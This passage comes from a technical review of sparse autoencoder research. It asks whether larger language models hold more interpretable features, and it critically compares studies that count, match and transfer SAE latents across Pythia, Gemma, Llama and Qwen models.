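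Error is a poor guide to whether the extra latents represent anything useful, so such a test should also include other measures. For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues used 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, and looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. Larger dictionaries generally did better. Scores improved as $k$ rose, then became worse at 512, close to the model's width of 768. SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, could provide common measures for the 2B and 9B series. The comparison would have to use scores at the same L0, because changing $k$ can affect the results as much as changing the dictionary size.

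### Counting latents in models of different sizes

A more direct approach is to count the meaningful latents in each model's dictionary. The largest reported difference is in *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which counted 433 interpretable features in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 14,022 in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-fold increase for a model with 16 times as many parameters. The paper concludes that larger models contain more separable features.

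Most SAEs learn from a single layer. ScopeSAE instead uses gradients to estimate, for each token, which layer's activation matters most for predicting the next token, then trains one dictionary on the selected activations. Zeng and colleagues made each dictionary eight times the model's width and raised $k$ for the wider models.

| Model | Width | Dictionary size | k | Features counted | Share of dictionary |
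|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

The 32-fold increase compares models from different families. Within the Llama family, the number of interpretable latents grows 2.6-fold while the dictionary doubles. Within the Qwen family, it grows 31-fold while the dictionary quadruples. The interpretable share of the dictionary therefore rises in both families, so dictionary size does not explain the whole increase. But $k$ grows by the same factors as the dictionary, which gives more latents a chance to be strongly active.

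The counting rule may favour wider models. Zeng and colleagues count a latent if its activation exceeds 15 in at least four contexts across 10 million tokens. Before training, they rescale each activation vector so that its entries have a standard deviation of 1, which makes its squared length equal to the model's width. If each latent's direction has length 1, an activation of 15 contributes a squared length of 225. That is 25% of the vector's squared length in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 11% in Llama-3.2-1B and 5.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. A latent in Qwen2.5-0.5B would therefore have to account for almost five times as large a share of the vector as one in Llama-3.1-8B before it counted.

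The word "interpretable" is also too strong, because a latent can satisfy the rule without having a clear meaning. Zeng and colleagues assessed meaning separately by having GPT-4o score a random sample of 100 latents from each method.

The count also varies for a single model. For Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary TopK SAE on layer 11 gave 2,916 features by the same rule, compared with 5,319 for ScopeSAE. Training ScopeSAE on three times as much text raised its count by only 5%, so the choice of activations had a much larger effect than the amount of training. That choice changed the count 1.8-fold, compared with the 2.6-fold difference between the two Llama models.

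In the Gemma 3 family, the number of active latents does not grow consistently with model size. *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how models decide which software tool to call, such as a weather service or a calendar. In a side analysis, it uses Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of about 16,000 latents to count the latents active for each of 15 tools. The table gives the average number per tool at two depths, for the base models and for the versions trained to follow instructions.

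| Model | Base, 50% depth | Instruction-tuned, 50% depth | Base, about 65% depth | Instruction-tuned, about 65% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 48 | 51 | 91 | 104 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 55 | 56 | 48 | 67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 68 | 66 | 80 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69 | 48 | 77 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70 | 53 | 79 | 46 |

Halfway through the layers of the base models, the count rises steadily with model size, from 48 to 70. About two thirds of the way through the layers of the instruction-tuned models, it falls steadily with size, from 104 to 46. In the other two columns, it goes up and down, so the apparent effect of size depends on the column.

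These numbers probably reflect the dictionaries more than the models. Many of the counts are close to 50, one of the L0 targets that McDougall and colleagues set at these depths. Prompts about tools are also unusual text, so a dictionary that averages 50 active latents on ordinary text could easily average 70 on them.

Wu and colleagues also counted the latents that were active above a low threshold for exactly one of the 15 tools. This count has more to do with the total number of features, since it measures how many distinct latents distinguish the tools. Halfway through the base models, the counts from smallest to largest model were 9, 11, 49, 28 and 62. The largest model has far more than the smallest, but the 12B has fewer than the 4B. Wu and colleagues warn that counts from different SAEs are not directly comparable, and the number of tool-specific latents was a poor predictor of how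 easily the researchers could change a model's choice of tool.

### Splitting and combining features

A larger dictionary can lower its error by splitting features that a smaller one already found. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. If such splitting continued indefinitely, dictionary size would measure how finely the researcher chose to divide the features, and the model would have no fixed number of features.

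*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested what larger dictionaries add by moving latents from one SAE into another, a method called SAE stitching. The experiments used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

The researchers compared the direction of each latent in the larger dictionary with every direction in the smaller one. They classed a latent as novel if its highest cosine similarity was below a threshold. Adding novel latents to the smaller dictionary usually reduced its error, so these latents carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed.

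Leask and colleagues called the remaining latents reconstruction latents, because they resembled latents already in the smaller dictionary. Adding one of these tended to increase the error, since the SAE then represented the same information twice. They therefore grouped similar latents from the two dictionaries and swapped each group as a whole. On average, the swaps reduced the error and the number of active latents. They converted a dictionary of 768 latents step by step into one of 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the others.

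A larger dictionary therefore captures additional information and also describes in more detail the information a smaller one already captured. The proportion of novel latents depends on the similarity threshold, which Leask and colleagues set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 after exploratory tests. This makes the proportion less useful for comparing how much a dictionary misses in models of different sizes.

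Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can use two for each object, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can use one for each object, such as "blue square", which halves the L0 without representing anything new.

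When a dictionary combines properties, the number of latents it needs grows quickly with the number of properties. Three properties with ten possible values each need 30 latents if the dictionary keeps them separate, and 1,000 if it has one for every combination. Combining them reduces the number of latents active at a time from three to one. If an SAE can use too few latents per token, training therefore favors combining features, which requires a much larger dictionary.

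To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions in an existing dictionary. The meta-SAE breaks each latent down into a few simpler components. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into components including scientists, Germany and famous people. The components tended to resemble latents in smaller dictionaries. Leask and colleagues conclude that enlarging SAEs is unlikely to produce one complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task.

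The components that humans find simpler are not necessarily the ones the model uses, though. A model might use a separate feature for Einstein whose direction is close to those for scientists and Germany because the concepts are related. The meta-SAE would still decompose that feature. The decomposition therefore shows that the directions share components, but not that the model lacks a separate feature for Einstein.

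### Do features persist as dictionaries grow?

Peng and colleagues defend the idea that a model has a definite set of features, which they call atoms. They assume that each activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set of $M$, and that the directions are distinct enough to tell apart. They prove that if the atoms also occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths, no finite dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents would need at least $2K$ active latents on some inputs.

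In the coloured shapes example, by contrast, nine combined latents use only one at a time instead of two. This works perfectly if the colour and shape always have the same relative strength. Suppose blue and square are perpendicular directions and a "blue square" latent contains equal parts of both. For an activation with 2 of blue and 1 of square, the latent leaves 10% of the squared length unexplained, while separate latents reconstruct it exactly. If the relative strengths vary freely, no finite number of combined latents can remove the error completely. But an SAE with too few active latents may still use the combined latent despite the 10% error on this object, because that leaves a latent for something else.

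Peng and colleagues also prove that dictionaries smaller than $M$ recover the most common atoms first, provided that $k$ has the right value. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $1/i^2$, a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than this minimum. If the theory holds, many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, rather than gradually being replaced as they would be if features split endlessly.

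To test this, they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so these dictionaries describe texts rather than individual tokens. $k$ rose from 32 for the smallest dictionaries to 128 for the largest. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger dictionaries.

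A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which a split feature could sometimes satisfy. If a broad feature and a narrower one have perpendicular directions, a latent with equal parts of both has a similarity of 0.71 to the broad one. That latent would count as a match even if it were active only when the narrow feature was present. Peng and colleagues therefore also compared when the latents were active. By this test, 59.7% and 66.4% persisted, so split features miscounted as matches can account for only a small part of the result.

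Persistence is better evidence of real features than dictionary size, but it is weak evidence of how many there are. About 3,000 Gemini directions persist, equal to 2.3% of the largest dictionary. The other latents in that dictionary may be rarer features, or combinations that would disappear in a dictionary ten times larger. Peng and colleagues found that larger dictionaries kept a similar number of broad features and added a long tail of narrower ones. This fits the theory but does not show how many narrow features there are in total.

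They also found that a feature that splits in a larger dictionary can reappear in an even larger one. In the Gemini dictionary with 512 latents, one latent activated on inputs starting with "a", including at least 88% of those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent activated on only 24% to 39% of the inputs starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", because narrower latents covered the others. With 131,072 latents, a single latent again covered at least 93% of each group, alongside separate, narrower latents.

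When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same $k$ as the largest, the temporary loss disappeared. This suggests that having too few active latents was the main cause of the splitting. The same problem could affect the comparison of the GPT-4 series, which used a $k$ of 32. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated a $k$ of about 200 for two much smaller language models. If GPT-4 is similar, its dictionaries probably contain many combined latents, and some of the extra latents that larger models needed could be combinations too.

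A better test of model size would use a suitable $k$ for each model and count the latents that persist as the dictionary grows. If that count levelled off, it would estimate the total number of features independently of dictionary size. It had not levelled off for the embedding models. On tests with known hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and species, the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents still performed best at every level.

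## Do small and large models share the same features?

Many latents in a small model's dictionary have a counterpart in a larger model's dictionary, and the matched latents have a similar arrangement in both. The scores for this similarity cover only the latents that researchers could match, so they would be high whether the larger model had only the small model's features or had many more as well. An unmatched latent is only weak evidence that the other model lacks the feature, because even two dictionaries trained on the same model differ in many of their latents. No published comparison has counted the features that only the larger model has.

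### Pairing latents by their activity

Researchers cannot compare latents from two models by their directions alone, because a direction has 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead ran the same text through both models, recorded each latent's strength on each token, and correlated every latent in one dictionary with every latent in the other. They then paired each latent in the smaller model's dictionary with its most highly correlated latent in the larger model's. This method requires both models to split text into the same tokens.

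They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces, line breaks or end-of-text markers, and pairs whose five strongest tokens had no word in common. They also dropped pairs in which several latents had the same partner. This left about 10% to 30% of the pairs, and typically 20%, which is roughly 3,300 pairs for a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

This procedure can exclude features that might distinguish a larger model. A latent for sarcasm could activate most strongly on different words in the two models and so fail the shared-word test. Rare features are also hard to pair. The Gemma comparison used 22,500 tokens, so a latent active on one token in 10,000 would be active about twice, too few times for a reliable correlation.

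### SVCCA and RSA

The surviving pairs give two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. Row $i$ of $X$ is the direction of the small model's latent in pair $i$, and row $i$ of $Y$ is the direction of its partner. Lan and colleagues used two measures to compare how the directions lie relative to one another.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts from the distance between every two latents in the same model:

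$$D_{ij}(X) = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert, \qquad D_{ij}(Y) = \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert$$

The RSA score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Suppose the small model's latents for Monday and Tuesday are 0.8 apart, and its latent for rage is 1.3 from Monday and 1.4 from Tuesday. If the corresponding distances in the larger model are 0.5, 1.2 and 1.3, they are in the same order, so the score is 1.

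Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first finds the dimensions along which the rows of each matrix vary most, and discards the rest. It then finds the weightings $a$ and $b$ of the remaining dimensions that give the most strongly correlated values across the pairs:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \text{corr}(Xa,\ Yb)$$

One such weighting might give high values to latents about time and low values to all others, in both models. The procedure then finds the next best weightings that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The SVCCA score is the average of the resulting correlations.

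Rotating either space leaves the RSA and SVCCA scores unchanged. Stretching a space along one dimension changes the distances that RSA compares but has little effect on SVCCA. Most latent directions are nearly perpendicular, so most distances are close to 1.41 and small differences can change the order of the distances. Both effects probably help explain why RSA scores are much lower than SVCCA scores for the same latents.

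SVCCA can find correlations by chance, especially when there are few feature pairs, so Lan and colleagues recomputed each score with the features paired at random. For Pythia-70m and 160m, nearly every combination of layers scored higher than the random pairings, except those involving the first layer of either model. Layers 1 to 3 of the smaller model were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the larger one.

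Comparing layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B gave an SVCCA of 0.70 and an RSA of 0.195, while random pairings gave 0.009 and 0.0004. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on the same two models and found a peak SVCCA of 0.73 (between layers 14 and 19) and a peak RSA of 0.22. The table also includes two groups of Pythia latents that Lan and colleagues selected by topic.

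| Models | Layers | Latents compared | SVCCA | SVCCA, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3 and 5 | 228 about time | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3 and 5 | 24 about emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 11 and 21 | Surviving pairs | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 14 and 19 | One-to-one pairs | 0.73 | At most 0.034 |

Two models can have latents that respond to much the same tokens but are arranged differently, so the answer depends on which kind of similarity is measured. Son and colleagues found the most similar arrangements in the middle layers, but the activity of paired latents was most strongly correlated near the end of the networks, at 0.74 for layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger one. SVCCA scores, which compare arrangements, averaged only 0.37 for pairs involving layer 39 of the larger model.

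### What a high score leaves open

These comparisons used dictionaries of equal size, with 32,768 latents for each Pythia model and 16,384 for each Gemma model. Suppose a small model has 20,000 features and a larger one has the same 20,000 plus 80,000 rarer ones. If each dictionary of 16,384 latents covers the most common features first, both will contain the same 16,384 features. Every latent will then have a perfect match, even though the small model lacks 80% of the larger model's features.

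The reverse error is also possible. Two models could have identical features, but if their dictionaries split some of those features differently, many latents would have no match. Neither error would show up in the scores, because they describe only the surviving pairs.

The scores don't isolate the effect of size either. Lan and colleagues also compared Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B, which have the same width and number of layers, and the SVCCA was only 0.3, with 7% of pairs surviving. The dictionaries differed in size and design, and the layer was a late one. These choices can evidently lower the score by more than a fourfold difference in parameters does.

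Son and colleagues conclude that researchers could develop interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model. This would work only if the shared features accounted for most of what the 9B model represents, and neither SVCCA nor RSA measures that.

### How well do two dictionaries for one model agree?

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with different seeds on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160m. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the two SAEs' latents one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings paired it with the same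 latent with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. Even if the larger model in a comparison were an exact copy of the small one, a new dictionary for it would fail to match 58% of the latents by this rule. An unmatched latent therefore need not represent something the other model lacks. The 42% isn't directly comparable with the 20% of pairs that typically survived between models, because Lan and colleagues matched latents by activity and applied other filters. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each one had no match in any of the others, and many of these had clear meanings.

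Dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared 30% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose report that smaller models tend to have more agreement between seeds, but so do smaller dictionaries, and the Llama dictionary was four times larger. They also learned that Google DeepMind used a single seed for every Gemma Scope dictionary. Using the same seed could inflate agreement between layers of one model, but it should matter less between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, because their different widths require starting matrices of different shapes.

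Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to estimate how reliably each latent recurs. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. About 52% of the latents had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 10% had a match in 5% or fewer. The recurring latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for the unstable ones. Removing the recurring latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

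The unstable latents rarely recurred individually, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with an artificial example of 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring, because each SAE divided the plane differently. Two models could likewise represent the same information in the same region even if their dictionaries have few matching latents there.

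Recurrence across seeds is still a useful filter. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, the proportion of stable latents fell sharply. Counting only recurring latents would therefore remove many that do not reflect anything the model learned, whereas filtering by interpretability score would keep many of them.

### A few very large activations distort the comparison

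In many models, a few entries of the residual stream become enormous on certain tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these values can place up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. An SAE can reconstruct that component with one latent pointing along it, or with several latents that point partly along it and cancel each other in other directions. TopK training does not favour either solution, so each seed produces a different combination.

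Removing one latent from such a combination disrupts the cancellation and worsens the model's predictions, so the latent looks important. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and three of the Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second SAE, depending on the model. Among 50 randomly chosen latents, the average was 19 to 27. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction, the proportion of important latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

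Gemma 2 2B and 9B were not badly affected. Their 50 most important latents already recurred 87% and 92% of the time, so this problem is unlikely to explain the SVCCA results for that pair. Agreement over whole dictionaries, which had four latents per model dimension, also changed little, staying between 44% and 68% for models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The drop from 42% to 30% that Paulo and Belrose saw may therefore be due more to dictionary size than to model size.

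On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents at least partly to rebuild the dominant direction. An L0 (number of active latents) of 64 on such a token is therefore weak evidence of how many properties of the text the model represents.

Reconstruction error becomes misleading as well. If the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

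$$\text{FVU}_{\text{reported}} \approx (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{elsewhere}}$$

In Delisle and Tan's data, $w_1$ is 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.70 for Gemma 2 9B. If SAEs for both models left 20% of the remaining variance unexplained, the reported FVUs would be 4.4% and 6.0%, so the larger model would appear harder to reconstruct.

Google's original Gemma Scope dictionaries mostly avoid this problem. In Gemma Scope 2, however, the error outside the dominant direction is typically about twice the reported error. Comparisons of the five Gemma 3 models that use the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries should therefore measure error excluding that direction.

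### Predicting which latents will recur

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to identify stable latents that takes less compute than training several SAEs on every model. They trained three SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-70m and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the others. The best single predictor of stability was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents were more likely to be stable, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

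A latent in a crowded region could match a neighbour of its true counterpart. To test for this, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched latents were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second best, so the matches appear to be genuine.

Combining crowding with five other statistics, they built a classifier that ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The same classifier worked on larger Pythia models without retraining:

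| Model | Classifier trained on Pythia-70m | Classifier trained on the same model | Share of latents that are stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 85% | 85% | 67% |
| Pythia-410m | 82% | 83% | 56% |

For Pythia-70m, 64% of the latents were stable. The share was lower for Pythia-410m, but its sparse autoencoders trained on half as many tokens, and stability rises with training, so the difference is not evidence that larger models have less stable features.

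The transfer shows that stable latents have similar geometric signs in all three models, but not that they represent the same things. With this result, researchers could train only one dictionary on a large model, select the latents likely to be stable, and look for just those in a smaller model. This may be difficult at a high L0. In Pythia-70m, the stable share fell from 64% with 64 active latents to 56% with 128 and 3% with 256, partly because most latents died at 256. If two larger models need about 200 active latents, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate, their dictionaries could therefore agree less between seeds.

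### Moving features from a small model to a large one

If two models represent the same features, a simple map between their residual streams should carry a feature from one to the other. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained such maps for pairs of models from the same family. Each map multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds an offset. For each pair, they trained one map from the small model to the large one and another back, to match the other model's activations and to reverse each other.

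To test the maps, the researchers converted one model's activations to the other model's space and back, then ran the rest of the original model on the result. A lower prediction loss indicates better maps.

| Models | Small model's loss | After a round trip through the larger | Larger model's loss | After a round trip through the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.14 | 3.29 |
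| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.53 | 2.36 | 2.66 |

The small models lose almost nothing, but this is weak evidence of shared features because a wider space can always hold a copy of a narrower one. The result for Gemma 2 9B is more informative. Its loss rises by 0.30, making it worse than the 2B model alone. The larger model therefore uses information that these maps do not preserve in the 2B's space. The 2B model may lack some of this information, and some may be lost because its space has 36% fewer dimensions. The maps are also imperfect, since the loss was 3.28 when the 2B model ran the early layers and the 9B model ran the rest, which is worse than for either model alone.

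The same maps can convert a whole SAE. An activation from the larger model is mapped down to the small model's space, passed through the small model's SAE, and mapped back up. Chen and colleagues report that, from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, this leaves 21% to 42% of the variance in the larger model's activations unexplained (an FVU of 0.21 to 0.42). Part of that gap comes from the small model's narrower space, since the converted latents can reach only 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. This result counts against using the 2B model's tools on the 9B model unchanged.

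A converted SAE is still a good starting point for training. For Pythia-160m, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than an SAE trained from scratch, even counting the computation used for the map. Many of the small model's latents must therefore already lie close to useful directions in the larger model.

Chen and colleagues then examined which latents transferred from GPT-2 small to medium. They had a language model change the topic of sentences but keep the structure, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They classed latents active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural and the rest as semantic. The structural latents mostly kept their role in the larger model, while the semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

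They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for increasingly specific meanings, while grammar and structure stay much the same. The results fit this idea, but the experiment can't test it directly because every latent came from the small model, so a feature found only in GPT-2 medium would never appear. The semantic latents that failed to transfer could be features that the larger model lacks or represents differently, or artefacts of one SAE.

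A related test used directions that make a model answer in a particular language. Directions transferred between Gemma 2 2B and 9B worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with generally better results for more common languages. This is consistent with models sharing common features more fully than rare ones, although directions for rare languages may also be harder to estimate or to map between models.

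### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can also train one dictionary for several models at once instead of matching separate dictionaries. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as latent 500, is meant to represent the same feature in all four. Half of the time during training, the four models jointly determine which latents are active. The other half, one randomly chosen model determines this for all four. Each model's latents must also help reconstruct the other models' activations.

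The shared dictionary kept 96.6% of the explained variance of separate SAEs. When 128 latents were selected separately for each model, about 59 were common to all four models on an average token. Most latents were used nearly equally across the models. Training rewarded this overlap, so it shows that a largely shared description is possible, but not that the models would have the same features without that pressure. The latents also affected the models' outputs somewhat differently. Scores for these effects had an average correlation of 0.48 across pairs of models.

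Ognev and colleagues added new models to an existing dictionary without changing its latents, by training only an encoder and decoder for each. Researchers could use this method to test the effect of model size directly, by building a dictionary from small models, adding progressively larger ones, and checking whether reconstruction gets worse relative to a dedicated SAE. The largest model added so far has about 2 billion parameters, and it reached 97% of a dedicated SAE's explained variance.

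Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, covered a wider range of sizes. They mapped the activations of several models into one 3,072-dimensional space and trained a single SAE there, with 32 active latents per input. For the same text, any two of five models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters had an average overlap of about 0.6 (the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either), or about 24 shared latents out of 32. Ten more models, with up to 14.8 billion parameters, could also be mapped into the same space.

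Kim and colleagues kept only models that a linear map could align with a Llama model, so these models are not a random sample. For the ten newly added models, the main test was whether an activation from one model could be used to pick out the activation for the same text among 3,600 from another. The match was correct at least 99.9% of the time, but picking one text out of 3,600 requires only about 12 bits of information, so a small set of shared features could be enough.

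OLMo 2 7B, the largest of the five main models, fitted the shared space least well. The space preserved 73% to 77% of the variance in its rescaled activations, compared with 97% to 99% for the other models. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model's width of 4,096, which exceeds the shared space's 3,072 dimensions. The lost variance might contain features that the smaller models lack, but the experiment cannot distinguish this possibility from the effect of having too few dimensions.

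### Searching for features that only the larger model has

A crosscoder comes closest to providing the missing count. It is an SAE that reads activations from two models and reconstructs both from one set of latents, with a separate decoder direction for each model. The lengths of the two directions indicate where a latent is useful. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses this comparison to follow features between stages of one model's training. For a small and a large model, it could take the form

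$$r_i = \frac{\lVert w_i^{\text{large}} \rVert}{\lVert w_i^{\text{small}} \rVert + \lVert w_i^{\text{large}} \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use latent $i$, and a value near 1 means only the larger one does. Counting the latents with values near 1 would give a first estimate of how many features only the larger model has.

The published crosscoders compare models that differ in more than size. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, which also differ in developer, design and training data. One version of its crosscoder reserves latents for each model in advance. This makes features exclusive to one model easier to find, but the researcher's choice of how many latents to reserve partly determines how many such features there are.

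*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) counts the latents found in only one of two models: an ordinary (dense) model and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. It finds significantly fewer latents specific to the mixture-of-experts model. The comparison is between designs, so it doesn't estimate how the number of such latents changes with model size.

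Even with two models from one family, a crosscoder would probably undercount the features exclusive to one model. Training under a fixed L0 favours shared latents because each one reduces the error for both models. Crosscoders are also unstable across seeds. In Delisle and Tan's tests on Pythia-1.4B, only 3–4% of the 50 most important latents recurred. Removing the dominant direction from both inputs raised this to 83–93%.

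Researchers could use separate dictionaries to count the features that two models share. They would need to measure matches in both directions and compare them with a baseline, the match rate between dictionaries trained on the same model with different random seeds. Suppose that 60% of each model's latents have a match in a second dictionary for the same model. If 57% of the small model's latents have a match in the larger model's dictionary, nearly all of the small model's reproducible latents are shared. If only 30% of the larger model's latents have a match in the small model's dictionary, about half of the larger model's reproducible latents have no counterpart. Researchers could then train larger dictionaries on the small model and repeat the search to see whether those features were missing from the model or only from its first dictionary.

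## What do measures other than counts of active latents show?

Larger models can detect some properties of a text with fewer neurons, need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, and tend to have latents that last longer. None of these measures gives the number of features per token, and most of the results would fit either an increase or no change in that number.

### How few neurons can detect a property?

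Sparse probing tests how few neurons are enough to detect a property the researcher has chosen in advance, such as whether a text is in French. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied it to the feed-forward neurons of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 properties in ten groups, including the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, capitalization, compound words such as "social security", and facts about people, such as occupation.

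For each property and layer, they trained classifiers that could use at most $k$ neurons, lowering $k$ in steps from 256 to 1. (Here $k$ counts neurons, not active latents.) They scored each classifier on new text by its F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged examples that really have the property, with recall $R$, the share of examples with the property that the classifier flags:

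$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A neuron that is active on all French text and on an equal amount of other text has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. If F1 stays high as $k$ falls, a few neurons are enough and the representation is sparse.

Representations became sparser with model size on average, but the effect depended on the property:

| Properties | Change in larger models |
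|---|---|
| Programming languages, facts about people | Fewer neurons are enough |
| Parts of speech, compound words | Little change |
| Some of the simplest plain-text properties | The smallest models seem to have the sparsest representations |

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two opposing mechanisms. One is the quantization hypothesis, under which larger models learn more of the rare features. Even a small model would represent parts of speech, while only a large one might have a neuron for a fact about a person. Under the other mechanism, a larger model divides a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, a feature they call ALL_CAPS, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A classifier would then need several neurons to detect capital letters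 in general, so the representation would appear less sparse.

Neither mechanism necessarily changes the number of features per token by much. Rare features add little to the average, and splitting a broad feature usually raises it only if the model also keeps the broad one. A model that kept its broad neuron should still score well in sparse probing with $k = 1$, so the poorer results of larger models on some simple properties suggest that narrower neurons replaced the broad ones. But the broad feature could still exist as a direction in the residual stream that no single neuron matches.

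The trend towards sparser representations has other possible causes. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so searching the largest gives over 40 times as many chances to find a neuron that happens to track a given property. A larger model may also have learned more about people's occupations, which would raise its score at every $k$.

Even when one neuron can detect a property, other neurons may carry the same information. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost only on French text and set them to zero one at a time. This raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

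### A smaller share of a larger number

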